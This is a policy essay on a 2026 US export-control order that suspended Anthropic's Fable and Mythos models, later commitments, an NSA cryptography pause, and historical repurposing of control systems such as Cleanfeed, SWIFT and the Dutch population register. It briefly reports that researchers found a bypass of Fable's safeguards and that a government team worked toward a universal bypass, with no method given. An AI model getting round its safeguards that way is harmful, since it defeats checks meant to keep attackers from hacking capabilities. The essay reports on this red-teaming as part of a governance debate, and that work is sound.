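Commerce used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Export controls usually start with a published rule listing a product and the places it may not go without a licence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can instead tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this as a power over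 activities that Commerce finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used it fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. The legal publication Lawfare explains that when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in Ohio asked Fable a question, the answer would count as an export to Canada.

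It is debatable whether someone who queries a model has received any controlled technology, because the weights stay on the server and only an answer comes back. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the government could have tried to control individual answers, which clearly do reach the user, but that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves. It adds that Commerce's export bureau has said merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Lawfare was more favorable to the government, calling the legal framework "facially plausible", though it would not say the same of the supply-chain designation. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as an unprecedented extension of export law to the mere use of a model.

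### How good was the government's security case?

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to press reports collected in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then told Amodei that the NSA had verified the problem. Semafor's source said that officials acted partly because they suspected that a group linked to China had gained access.

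Officials had other reasons to be nervous. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a British government team testing Fable had announced "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass, which would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June that the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos had, within hours, broken into almost all the classified systems it was tested on. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no agency has publicly confirmed this.

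Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood what Amazon found. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same software flaws, and all eight models tested on the most worrying task could do it, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. The bypass had let users do something that Fable's filters blocked as a precaution, but it hadn't given them the hacking skills Anthropic reserved for Mythos. Anthropic says researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

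If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass was a small problem, but most of the results came after the shutdown. On 12 June officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well and confirmation from their own experts, and the developer had spent two months explaining how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Officials could reverse a suspension, but nobody could take back what a hostile government had learned from Mythos. A pause of a few days to check the evidence seems defensible to me.

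The terms of the pause are harder to defend. Anyone who knew the bypass could use it regardless of nationality, so an order against foreigners would have left American criminals with access. It would also have shut out a British hospital and any foreign engineers at Anthropic who were needed to repair the filters. Mythos was an odd target for an order about a bypass of Fable's filters, because its vetted users already had some of those filters lifted. The suspicion about China might explain why the order covered Mythos, but the government has published no evidence for that suspicion.

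Some people thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who couldn't tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Commerce didn't send a similar letter about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though Anthropic said that model could do the same things without a bypass. But the White House had spent weeks trying to repair its relationship with Anthropic, and Nextgov reports that the NSA was among the users who lost access to Mythos.

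Commerce kept the letter private and didn't publicly explain how a hacking tool fell under its powers. It also hasn't published what the NSA tested, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted to a minor bypass or knew about something worse.

### What it took to get the models back

Mythos returned first, with about 100 organisations regaining access. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026) and Tech Policy Press. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to the organisations named in an annex to the letter, or to their foreign employees.

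For four days, the government allowed Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, and prohibited Fable, which had more. This made sense because Mythos, unlike Fable, had a list of known users, and Commerce could decide which of them it trusted.

The US government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so people who used Fable to write and repair software got a somewhat worse product because of a negotiation they had no part in.

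Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before broad release. It would quickly report serious bypasses and misuse, and show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. It would provide teams of its own staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research. Finally, it would help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

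Some of these commitments were not new, since Anthropic had let the government test its models for nearly two years. The published documents don't make the commitments a condition for lifting the controls, and a company that supports government testing might have offered them anyway. But Anthropic offered them while two of its main products were off the market or had only just come back. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He didn't define that aim, which is much broader than fixing one bypass.

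OpenAI changed its plans after conversations with officials, without receiving a letter. On 26 June it said it would initially limit three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, but that it didn't want such government reviews to become the long-term default. Participation in the order's framework was still voluntary, but developers now knew that Commerce could intervene at short notice.

### The cryptography request

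By December the NSA had become involved in research that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released to anyone. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both had told the government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration then asked the leading developers to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

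It is unclear how fully the companies complied. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them had paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument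 that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies seem to have been complying with the government while telling it that they disagreed.

According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography. The NSA would see important findings first, and commercial users would be less able to look for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters couldn't find out whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

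The NSA has a reason unrelated to protecting the public for wanting to see findings first. It reads other countries' messages, so it benefits from knowing about weaknesses that others haven't fixed. So far it has behaved more like a protector. On 2 December it publicly urged everybody to move to the newer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. But if it saw every finding first, outsiders couldn't know which ones it had kept to itself.

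The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the government's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. But OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" because encryption is a special case. VandeHei also considered the government's approach smart and proactive.

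He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He didn't name the models or explain how officials stopped them. If his account is right, the voluntary screening in the June order has become hard to refuse, even though no published rule requires it.

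### Why the order in June hit everyone

Lutnick's letter applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access to Fable too. Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Suppose an American hospital has 1,000 employees using Fable through one company account, and 100 of them are foreign nationals. Anthropic can see the account and the hospital's address, but it doesn't know who the 100 are. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Even a passport wouldn't settle every case, because US export rules generally don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. The hospital may also have software that automatically sends requests to Fable for whoever is logged in. Anthropic would have needed the hospital to sort this out on a Friday evening, and a mistake could have been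 a crime, so switching off the model was the only safe way to comply.

If Anthropic had already checked everyone's nationality, it could have complied with the order by changing a setting. Americans would have kept Fable, and most of the people who lost it would have had no vote in the United States and little influence with Congress. The government would have been under much less pressure to lift the order after 18 days. It could also have used the same data to ask for a narrower restriction, such as cutting off the citizens of one country during a trade dispute.

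In *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), the American judge Robert Jackson warned that officials who can choose a few people to apply a rule to will "escape the political retribution" they would face if it applied to many. Because Anthropic had no nationality checks, the government couldn't have it exclude foreign users without also excluding American companies and the government's own spies. This gave foreign users some protection against being singled out.

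Because of this protection, millions of people who posed no danger lost a tool they had paid for, including some who were defending networks. If the government had been right about an urgent threat from one foreign group, nationality checks would have let it act against that threat with much less damage. Whether the checks help or do harm therefore depends on whether the order is justified, and a developer has to decide whether to build them before it knows that.

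Companies now have a legal reason to build controls based on users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need such controls internally. It warns that the duty could extend to automated agents and to any internal tool that passes data to a controlled model. Anthropic's vetting programme already requires individuals to show government-issued identification, which reveals nationality if it is a passport, though not if it is an American driving licence. A clearance requirement for cryptography would go further, since the United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. Reuters reported that companies would have to seek exemptions or leave the research to American staff. One source added that some foreign cryptographers could be forbidden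 to see their own work.

### Did the safety restriction give the state its power?

Some observers blamed Anthropic for what happened in June. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, argued that a company can't describe its product "as a munition in every press release" and then be surprised when a government believes it. On this reading, the restriction Anthropic built for safety reasons gave the government both a justification for taking control and the means to do it.

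A good objection to this is that the letter covered Fable, the version for everybody, as well as Mythos. Commerce relied on export law and on Anthropic's ability to switch off the servers that run the model, so it could have sent the same letter to a company that had never vetted a user. If Anthropic had released Mythos to the public without any filters, officials would probably have had more reason to send the letter.

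The table compares other ways Anthropic could have released the model, to show what hosting alone gave the government and what the restriction added.

| How the developer releases the model | Could an order switch it off? | Could the government readmit chosen users first? | Could it get stricter filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | No, because users have copies | No | Only in later versions |
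| Hosted, with no filters or vetting | Yes | Only after someone draws up a list | Only after someone builds them |
| Hosted, with filters for everyone | Yes | Only after someone draws up a list | Yes, quickly |
| Hosted, with filters and a vetted version | Yes | Yes | Yes, quickly |

Hosting alone made the shutdown possible, and the shutdown did the most damage. The restriction had more influence on what happened afterwards. The government could readmit about 100 organisations to Mythos because a vetted version existed, and it got a stricter filter within two weeks because Anthropic already had filters and a team working on them. Negotiating either of these with a company that offered one unfiltered model to everyone would have taken much longer.

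The events of June therefore suggest that private safety restrictions make a government's power to cut people off more precise, but they are poor evidence that the restrictions create that power. They also don't show that the government captured Glasswing in order to misuse it, because it isn't publicly known to have used the annex to favour an ally or punish a critic. But Commerce was in practice a controller of both models from 12 to 30 June, although nobody there could log in to Anthropic's servers.

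Amodei's sincerity made little difference to any of this. He had refused the Pentagon despite serious consequences, and that is good evidence that he meant what he said about surveillance and weapons. When the Commerce Department's letter came, Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but switched off both models the same evening.

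## How often have older control systems been turned to other uses?

Structural judgement depends partly on a prediction that once a system for controlling people exists, somebody will find another use for it. Glasswing was only eight months old in December 2026, too new to test this, but web filters, phone networks, population registers and payment systems have been around long enough. Nobody has counted how often the prediction comes true, but the histories of individual systems show who changed their purpose and whether those people could have got the same result without the system.

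### A web filter for child abuse images

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, began blocking web pages that showed child sexual abuse, though no law required it to. Its filter, Cleanfeed, checked customers' requests against a list from a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation.

Even then, some people expected copyright owners to want the filter too. McIntyre (2011) recalls in *Newzbin2* that a BT director responded that BT "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great, and that copyright owners were unlikely to pick BT as a defendant anyway.

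Seven years later, six film studios asked a British court to make BT block Newzbin2, a website that helped people find pirated films. The studios had already won a case against the original site, Newzbin, and its operator had gone into administration, but the copy soon appeared on servers in Sweden, Silicon UK reported. A film industry representative said they chose BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place".

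British copyright law allowed a judge to order any internet provider to block a site if the provider knew its customers were using its service to infringe copyright. Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the film studios in the High Court's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation and others -v- British Telecommunications PLC* (2011). The final order, which appears in 451 Unavailable's *UK/HC10C04385/Newzbin2 BT*, covered customers "to whose internet service the system known as Cleanfeed is applied", so the copyright block applied to the same customers as Cleanfeed, the child protection filter.

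The studios might have won without Cleanfeed, but it made their case much easier. McIntyre argues that it deprived BT of two defences: that there was no clear legal basis for imposing a blocking system, and that BT's obligations would be unclear. Arnold answered that the studios only wanted "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose", and that BT had not called the cost excessive. Without Cleanfeed, he would have had to order BT to build or buy a filter, and BT could have argued about the design and the price.

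In 2014 the High Court extended website blocking to sites that sold counterfeit goods, at the request of Cartier and Montblanc. According to ISPreview (2018), the internet providers objected that trade mark law, unlike copyright law, had no provision for blocking websites, and that few people visited these sites, but they lost. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court in 2018, the dispute was about who should pay, and the court ruled that the brand owners should pay for each block. According to the Kluwer Trademark Blog (2018), the providers had agreed to exclude the cost of the blocking systems themselves, which they needed anyway for child abuse images and parental controls. Cartier therefore had to pay only for adding the counterfeit sellers' websites to an existing system.

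The new use may also have made the filter less effective at its original purpose, blocking child abuse material, because it gave people who only wanted free films a reason to defeat it. Newzbin2's representative warned that keeping the site available might involve attempts to break Cleanfeed.

### Phone tapping by the wrong people

Police in most countries can listen to a suspect's phone calls if they have legal authority. Manufacturers therefore build an interception function into telephone switches, the computers that connect calls.

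From about August 2004 until March 2005, somebody used the wiretap function built into Vodafone Greece's switches to listen illegally to more than 100 people. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, members of the cabinet, the mayor of Athens and journalists, according to The Intercept (2015). The intruders, whose identity is still disputed, had installed software on the switches that took advantage of the function. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin concluded in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that built-in wiretap facilities "are really dangerous, and are easily abused".

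The intruders could have bugged a few ministers without this function, but listening to 100 phones through one company's network would have been much harder if they had needed to write a whole interception system themselves.

In the United States, a 1994 law called CALEA requires phone companies to make their networks easy to tap. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) describes how the law's scope grew. The FBI's director told Congress in 1994 that it would apply only to telephone networks and not to the internet. In 2003 the FBI asked to extend it to phone calls made over the internet, and the communications regulator agreed two years later. An appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one, though the dissenting judge called it "gobbledygook".

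Intruders linked to China broke into several American phone companies in 2024. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information related to court-ordered surveillance. Landau thought the breach almost certainly resulted from CALEA, though she acknowledged that no technical details were public. She argued that if the intruders saw the surveillance orders, China would know which of its spies the United States had discovered and which it had missed.

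CALEA probably wasn't the reason the intruders broke into the phone companies. American officials said in December that the intruders seemed to want wide access to Americans' information (Fortune, 2024). That would have given them good reason to attack even without the interception systems. But without CALEA, they would have found less about surveillance. Landau explains that phone companies used to keep wiretap orders in local offices, and that CALEA led them to store the orders more centrally.

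Landau, Bellovin and fellow researcher Matt Blaze had warned years earlier that companies selling internet calls wouldn't pay for highly secure interception software, because their normal business didn't depend on it. An official who had been in charge of this work at the NSA told Landau that the agency had found security problems in every interception-ready switch it tested. An AI developer has a better reason to protect its access controls, since its customers and reputation depend on them. It is therefore less likely to neglect them, though intruders may want to get in just as much.

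### The Dutch population register

Before the Second World War, Dutch officials built an unusually complete population register. According to DataEthics, Professor Methorst, who directed the national statistics office in the 1920s, wanted to use statistics for planning and "improving" the population. Jacob Lentz, a civil servant, helped introduce a personal card for each resident that recorded their religion, address and family.

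Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. On 3 February 1941 the Dutch authorities, acting on Nazi orders, announced that all Jews must register with their municipality. Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* explains that officials added the information to the existing cards and attached a tab to each one to make it easy to find. By August they had registered 160,820 people, including 140,552 whom the Nazis classified as Jews and about 20,000 as half or quarter Jewish.

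From April 1941 the Dutch also had to get identity cards with a photograph and a fingerprint, which Lentz had designed. Officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* calls the cards an important tool for finding Jews, members of the resistance and people avoiding forced labour. Kenyon College's *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities* describes how the occupiers turned Lentz's records into a central register of Jews. They didn't need a court order or a new organisation, because they controlled the government and its civil servants already had the records.

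According to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, up to 75% of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died under the occupation, compared with about 40% of the 66,000 in Belgium and a quarter of the 320,000 in France. Many historians have considered registration an essential step in the persecution. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009) distinguishes this claim from the weaker one that registration was a useful aid.

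The stronger claim is hard to defend. The Nazis murdered most of the Jews in Poland without anything like Lentz's cards. The police in Paris had a large card file of Jews, but most Jews in France survived. Survival rates also varied considerably between Dutch towns that used the same register. And committed Nazis ran the occupation government in the Netherlands, which was not the case in Belgium for most of the war.

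The weaker claim seems right, and people at the time certainly believed it. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry, but destroyed only some of the cards. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central copies, killing about 60 people. By then the Germans had deported most of the country's Jews.

No access restriction on an AI model has done anything remotely comparable. But the case shows how little control people have over records once somebody else has them. A family that told a clerk its religion in 1938 couldn't take the answer back in 1941, and the clerk's intentions no longer mattered.

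### SWIFT and "weaponised interdependence"

In the early 1970s the bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain that its American competitors and banks in Europe worried about relying on it. A group of them therefore founded SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels whose network banks use to send each other payment instructions. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

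European competition law helped SWIFT grow. SWIFT had refused to admit the French post office, which ran a banking business. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open up its membership. This protected applicants from unfair refusals, but it also led more institutions to depend on a single network.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for the data. SWIFT couldn't easily resist, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. It supplied data to the Treasury under an arrangement that stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006.

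Governments later used SWIFT to cut off banks. In 2012 the European Union, worried about Iran's nuclear programme and under pressure from the United States, banned SWIFT from serving certain Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". The United States threatened sanctions again in 2018, after leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran, and SWIFT removed major Iranian institutions even though the EU opposed this.

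Farrell and Newman use the term "weaponised interdependence" for the way governments can exploit a network's hubs. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where everyone else already is. A government with power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few people could watch everybody. The government can also cut an opponent off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. A company that hosts an AI model can do both, since it can store requests and close accounts.

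To use its power over a hub, a government also needs suitable laws and agencies. The EU had legal power over SWIFT, but its decision-making was so divided that it probably wouldn't have acted against Iran without American pressure. The United States had the Treasury's sanctions office and powers it gained after 2001.

Without SWIFT, the United States and the EU could still have shut Iranian banks out of their own markets. Farrell and Newman think this would have been far less effective, because Iran could have found other financial partners. SWIFT is a closer parallel to hosting in general than to Glasswing's list of approved users, because it wasn't built as a safety restriction. Hosting is what made it possible to switch off Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

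### Restrictions that ended or never started

The United States made its satellite navigation system, GPS, less accurate for civilians to stop enemies using it against American forces. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Bill Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian positions became up to ten times more accurate. In 2007 the government announced that it would buy future satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal, so that a later president couldn't easily bring the restriction back.

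By 2000 the restriction wasn't doing much good. The US Coast Guard was already broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error, and the armed forces had found ways to deny the signal in a particular region. A growing number of civilians and businesses also wanted better accuracy.

Export restrictions on encryption followed a similar path. In the early 1990s American companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad, so they often gave foreign customers a weaker version. But foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and American companies complained that they were losing sales. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong products to most customers after a technical review.

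Encryption is a less reassuring example than GPS. In the late 1990s the government offered easier licences to companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the keys. It was using a restriction on foreigners to influence products that Americans would use as well. The effects continued after 2000, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, which attackers could break. The general system of export licences also survived, and the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic in 2026.

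Farrell and Newman give a mixed example. The United States had many of the internet's hubs on its territory, but it hardly ever used them as chokepoints to cut other countries off. Its leaders thought an open internet was good for democracy and for American companies, and they had few legal tools for forcing those companies to exclude anyone. In 2016 the government even gave up its contract with ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names, and with it an implicit veto. But the government did not hold back from using the same hubs as a panopticon, and the NSA collected enormous amounts of information from them.

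Apple abandoned a photo-scanning system before anyone could repurpose it. In August 2021 it announced software that would check iPhone photos, before the phone uploaded them to Apple's servers, against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Critics warned that a government could demand that Apple add other images, such as political ones. Apple replied that it would refuse, but it postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. The following year it explained that scanning for one kind of material could lead to bulk surveillance.

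Apple and BT had the same good purpose and heard almost the same warning. BT thought it could cancel its filter if others tried to take it over, and a court proved it wrong. Apple cancelled its software before it ran on anyone's phone, which gave up a chance to catch people who were sharing images of abuse. Nobody can know whether a government would have succeeded in repurposing the software.

### Why a list of abuses gives no rate

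These examples don't show how often repurposing happens, because people mostly study control systems that have caused a scandal. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), for instance, examines the role of population data systems in human rights abuses. Studying such cases is a good way to learn how abuses happen, but it leaves out the many registers that governments have used only to plan schools and send tax bills.

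Suppose people repurpose 20 of 1,000 control systems, a rate of 2%. Scholars and journalists write about all 20, but about only 10 of the other 980. Someone who reads all of this work will know of 30 systems, two-thirds of them repurposed. Even though every article is accurate, the reader's estimate will be more than 30 times the true rate.

There are also errors in the other direction, because some repurposing stays secret. For almost five years after 2001, a careful researcher would have counted SWIFT among the systems that nobody had repurposed. Other systems haven't existed long enough for repurposing to be likely. SWIFT operated for 24 years before the Treasury's subpoenas, and Cleanfeed for seven before the order about Newzbin2. If the chance of repurposing were 2% a year, it would be about 1.3% over eight months and about 38% over 24 years. The absence of a scandal at Glasswing so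 far is therefore very weak evidence that it is safe.

A better study would choose its cases without looking at how they turned out. For example, it could take every national web filter that began before 2010 and check what each one blocks now. It would need many cases, because even if a researcher picked 60 at random and found no repurposing, the true rate could still be about 5%.

A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. GPS shows that a government can give up a restriction completely, and Cleanfeed shows that a company may not be allowed to switch off its own filter.

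### When is a new use objectionable?

Some new uses are good, so counting every change of purpose as an abuse would overstate the number of abuses. For example, the American military built GPS for itself, and ambulance drivers now use it to find patients.

Many scholars call the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose "function creep". Bert-Jaap Koops's *The concept of function creep* (2021) examines why this should be a problem, and defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change has to alter the system's real purpose without people noticing how big the change is. Koops thinks the term is useful because it makes people debate a change that had looked like another small step.

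The secret use of SWIFT's records fits this definition well. For almost five years, banks sending payment instructions were also unknowingly supplying evidence to the US Treasury. After 2006 Europeans argued about the programme, and the United States sent senior officials to defend it. The European Commission eventually judged the programme important and efficient. Farrell and Newman add that European governments quietly approved as long as the Americans shared what they found.

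The order against BT is a weaker example. It changed what Cleanfeed was for, but a judge made it in public, under a law passed by Parliament, after hearing BT's objections. Someone who thinks the decision was wrong can still accept that the process was legitimate. Fable 5's hidden limits on building AI come closer to Koops's idea, because a user who received a weakened answer had no way of noticing.

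Koops's definition leaves out the worst case, the registration of Jews, because the Dutch authorities announced it openly, so it wasn't imperceptible, and its victims had no safe way to contest it. It also helps to ask whether people would accept a system built only for the new use. A register for finding Jews would fail this test, but a filter for pirated films might pass, since Parliament had already allowed courts to act against them.

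An essay published by the AI Now Institute objects that Koops's approach treats function creep as an exception, when the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. This gives designers a good reason to expect new uses, but it doesn't help much in judging them, because good and bad uses rely on the same flexibility.

### What the repurposed systems had in common

The systems that people repurposed seem to differ from the rest in that their operators could easily single out a particular target and the people affected had little chance of going elsewhere.

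| System | Could the operator single out a target? | Could those affected go elsewhere? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanfeed | Yes, website by website | Not easily, once all the large providers had to block | Courts used it for copyright and similar blocks for trade marks |
| Phone interception | Yes, phone by phone | No, since they didn't know about it | Intruders spied on politicians and officials |
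| Dutch register | Yes, person by person | Only by hiding or fleeing | Occupiers used it for persecution |
| SWIFT | Yes, bank by bank | Hardly | Governments used it for surveillance and sanctions |
| GPS degradation | No, it affected all civilians | Yes, with corrected signals | Government ended it |
| Encryption licences | Yes, product by product | Increasingly, by buying from foreign suppliers | Government relaxed them, after using them to promote key recovery |

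Political influence also mattered. Inaccurate GPS annoyed boat owners, surveyors and an entire industry, and the encryption rules cost software companies money, and these groups could lobby. Iranian banks had little influence in Washington, and Dutch Jews had no protection from the government that was registering them. In each repurposed system, someone who wanted something from it could command the operator or break in. This is a hypothesis to test on other systems, because there are so few cases and the features were chosen after the outcomes were known.

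Access restrictions on AI models have the first feature. Anthropic can close one account or adjust the filters for one group of users at least as cheaply as BT could block a website. It is less certain that they have the second feature, because a model doesn't stay exclusive for long.

SWIFT became harder to leave as more banks joined, whereas a frontier model becomes easier to replace as rivals catch up. OpenAI caught up with Mythos within weeks. In this respect, Mythos is more like encryption software in the 1990s, when the restriction became much less effective as foreign products improved.

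This is less reassuring about the access system than about any one model, because a developer can reuse the same list of users, filters and identity checks for its next model. Suppose it releases a new model every six months and rivals take four months to match each one. Each model is exclusive for only four months, but the developer has an exclusive capability two-thirds of the time. A rival also doesn't help a foreign customer much if both companies have to obey the same government. In 2012 the United States needed Europe's cooperation to cut Iran off from SWIFT, but it doesn't need another country's cooperation to order Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to cut off a customer.

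Farrell and Newman argue that governments weaken their own hubs if they use them too aggressively, because others start to build alternatives. After the American threats of 2018, Germany's foreign minister proposed separate European payment channels. A government that often cut foreigners off from AI models would similarly encourage them to use open-weight models or develop their own. That gives it good reason to use the power sparingly if its advantage could last for decades, but less reason if the advantage will be gone in four months.

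## When is a restriction worth the power it creates?

A restriction that someone may later misuse can still be worth having if it prevents enough harm in the meantime. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April 2026, attackers could have used it against software that nobody had yet had time to fix. Critics of the power Glasswing gave Anthropic need to show that the risk of misuse outweighed this protection, or that there was a better way to provide it.

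### The case for resilience

In July 2023 some researchers wanted governments to license the development of the largest models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that this would increase the danger. In his view, nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make such a pen, so companies can prevent misuse only by keeping the model to themselves and selling a limited service based on it. If AI becomes very powerful, the few people with full access will have a huge advantage. Ambitious people will then try to steal the weights, or get senior jobs at the companies and agencies that control them. Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI instead, and to hold people liable for the harm they do with it.

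Much of this applies to Glasswing, although Howard was writing about permission to build a model and Glasswing restricts the use of a finished one. His alternative, liability, is weaker against the attackers who worried Anthropic. It deters people a court can reach, and courts usually can't reach a criminal gang or an intelligence service in another country.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience (making society better able to withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI) to non-proliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands). They think non-proliferation is hard to enforce because many people know how to build models and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that it makes everyone rely on a few companies, so one failure can do a lot of damage. They think most defences belong outside the model. A model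 asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the context to tell whether it is for marketing or for stealing passwords, but an email provider can check the sender and scan the links.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Glasswing. Other developers will soon have models like Mythos, so restricting it only delays the spread of its capabilities. Meanwhile, the US government was tightening controls on models and proposing to cut $700 million from the budget of its cyber defence agency. The essay recommends spending money and effort on faster repairs and sturdier systems. It concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for the first model of its kind, but warns that less friendly companies could exploit the precedent.

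Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He objects to a handful of companies deciding who can do frontier research, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons with its own computing power and access to the best models, so that outside scientists can find mistakes the companies miss. He admits the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. The commons would also have to decide which researchers could use a model as dangerous as Mythos, so the power to restrict access would be shared more widely but would still exist.

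AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models unless there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply. It judged that the best models at the time gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. For hacking, that judgment was out of date within eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured. Someone who accepts the AI Frontiers test could therefore have supported Glasswing in April.

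### The case for a temporary limit

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Glasswing as a head start for defenders. This answers part of the resilience argument, because repairing software takes time and a restriction can give defenders some of that time.

AISI also sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It points out that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer that withholds a model can still release it later. That is a good reason for caution while the evidence is thin, as long as whoever controls the restriction remains willing to lift it.

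Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued for distributing powerful AI widely so that a "balance of power" keeps people safe. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replies in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that nobody knows whether this balance would be stable, or how much damage attackers would do before it settled. He notes that Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats, which suggests that even Zuckerberg doesn't fully trust the balance. Wroe wants accountable, elected governments to regulate access. The Commerce Department's private letter in June made government regulation look bad, but a statute with proper procedures could work better.

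### How long does a lead last?

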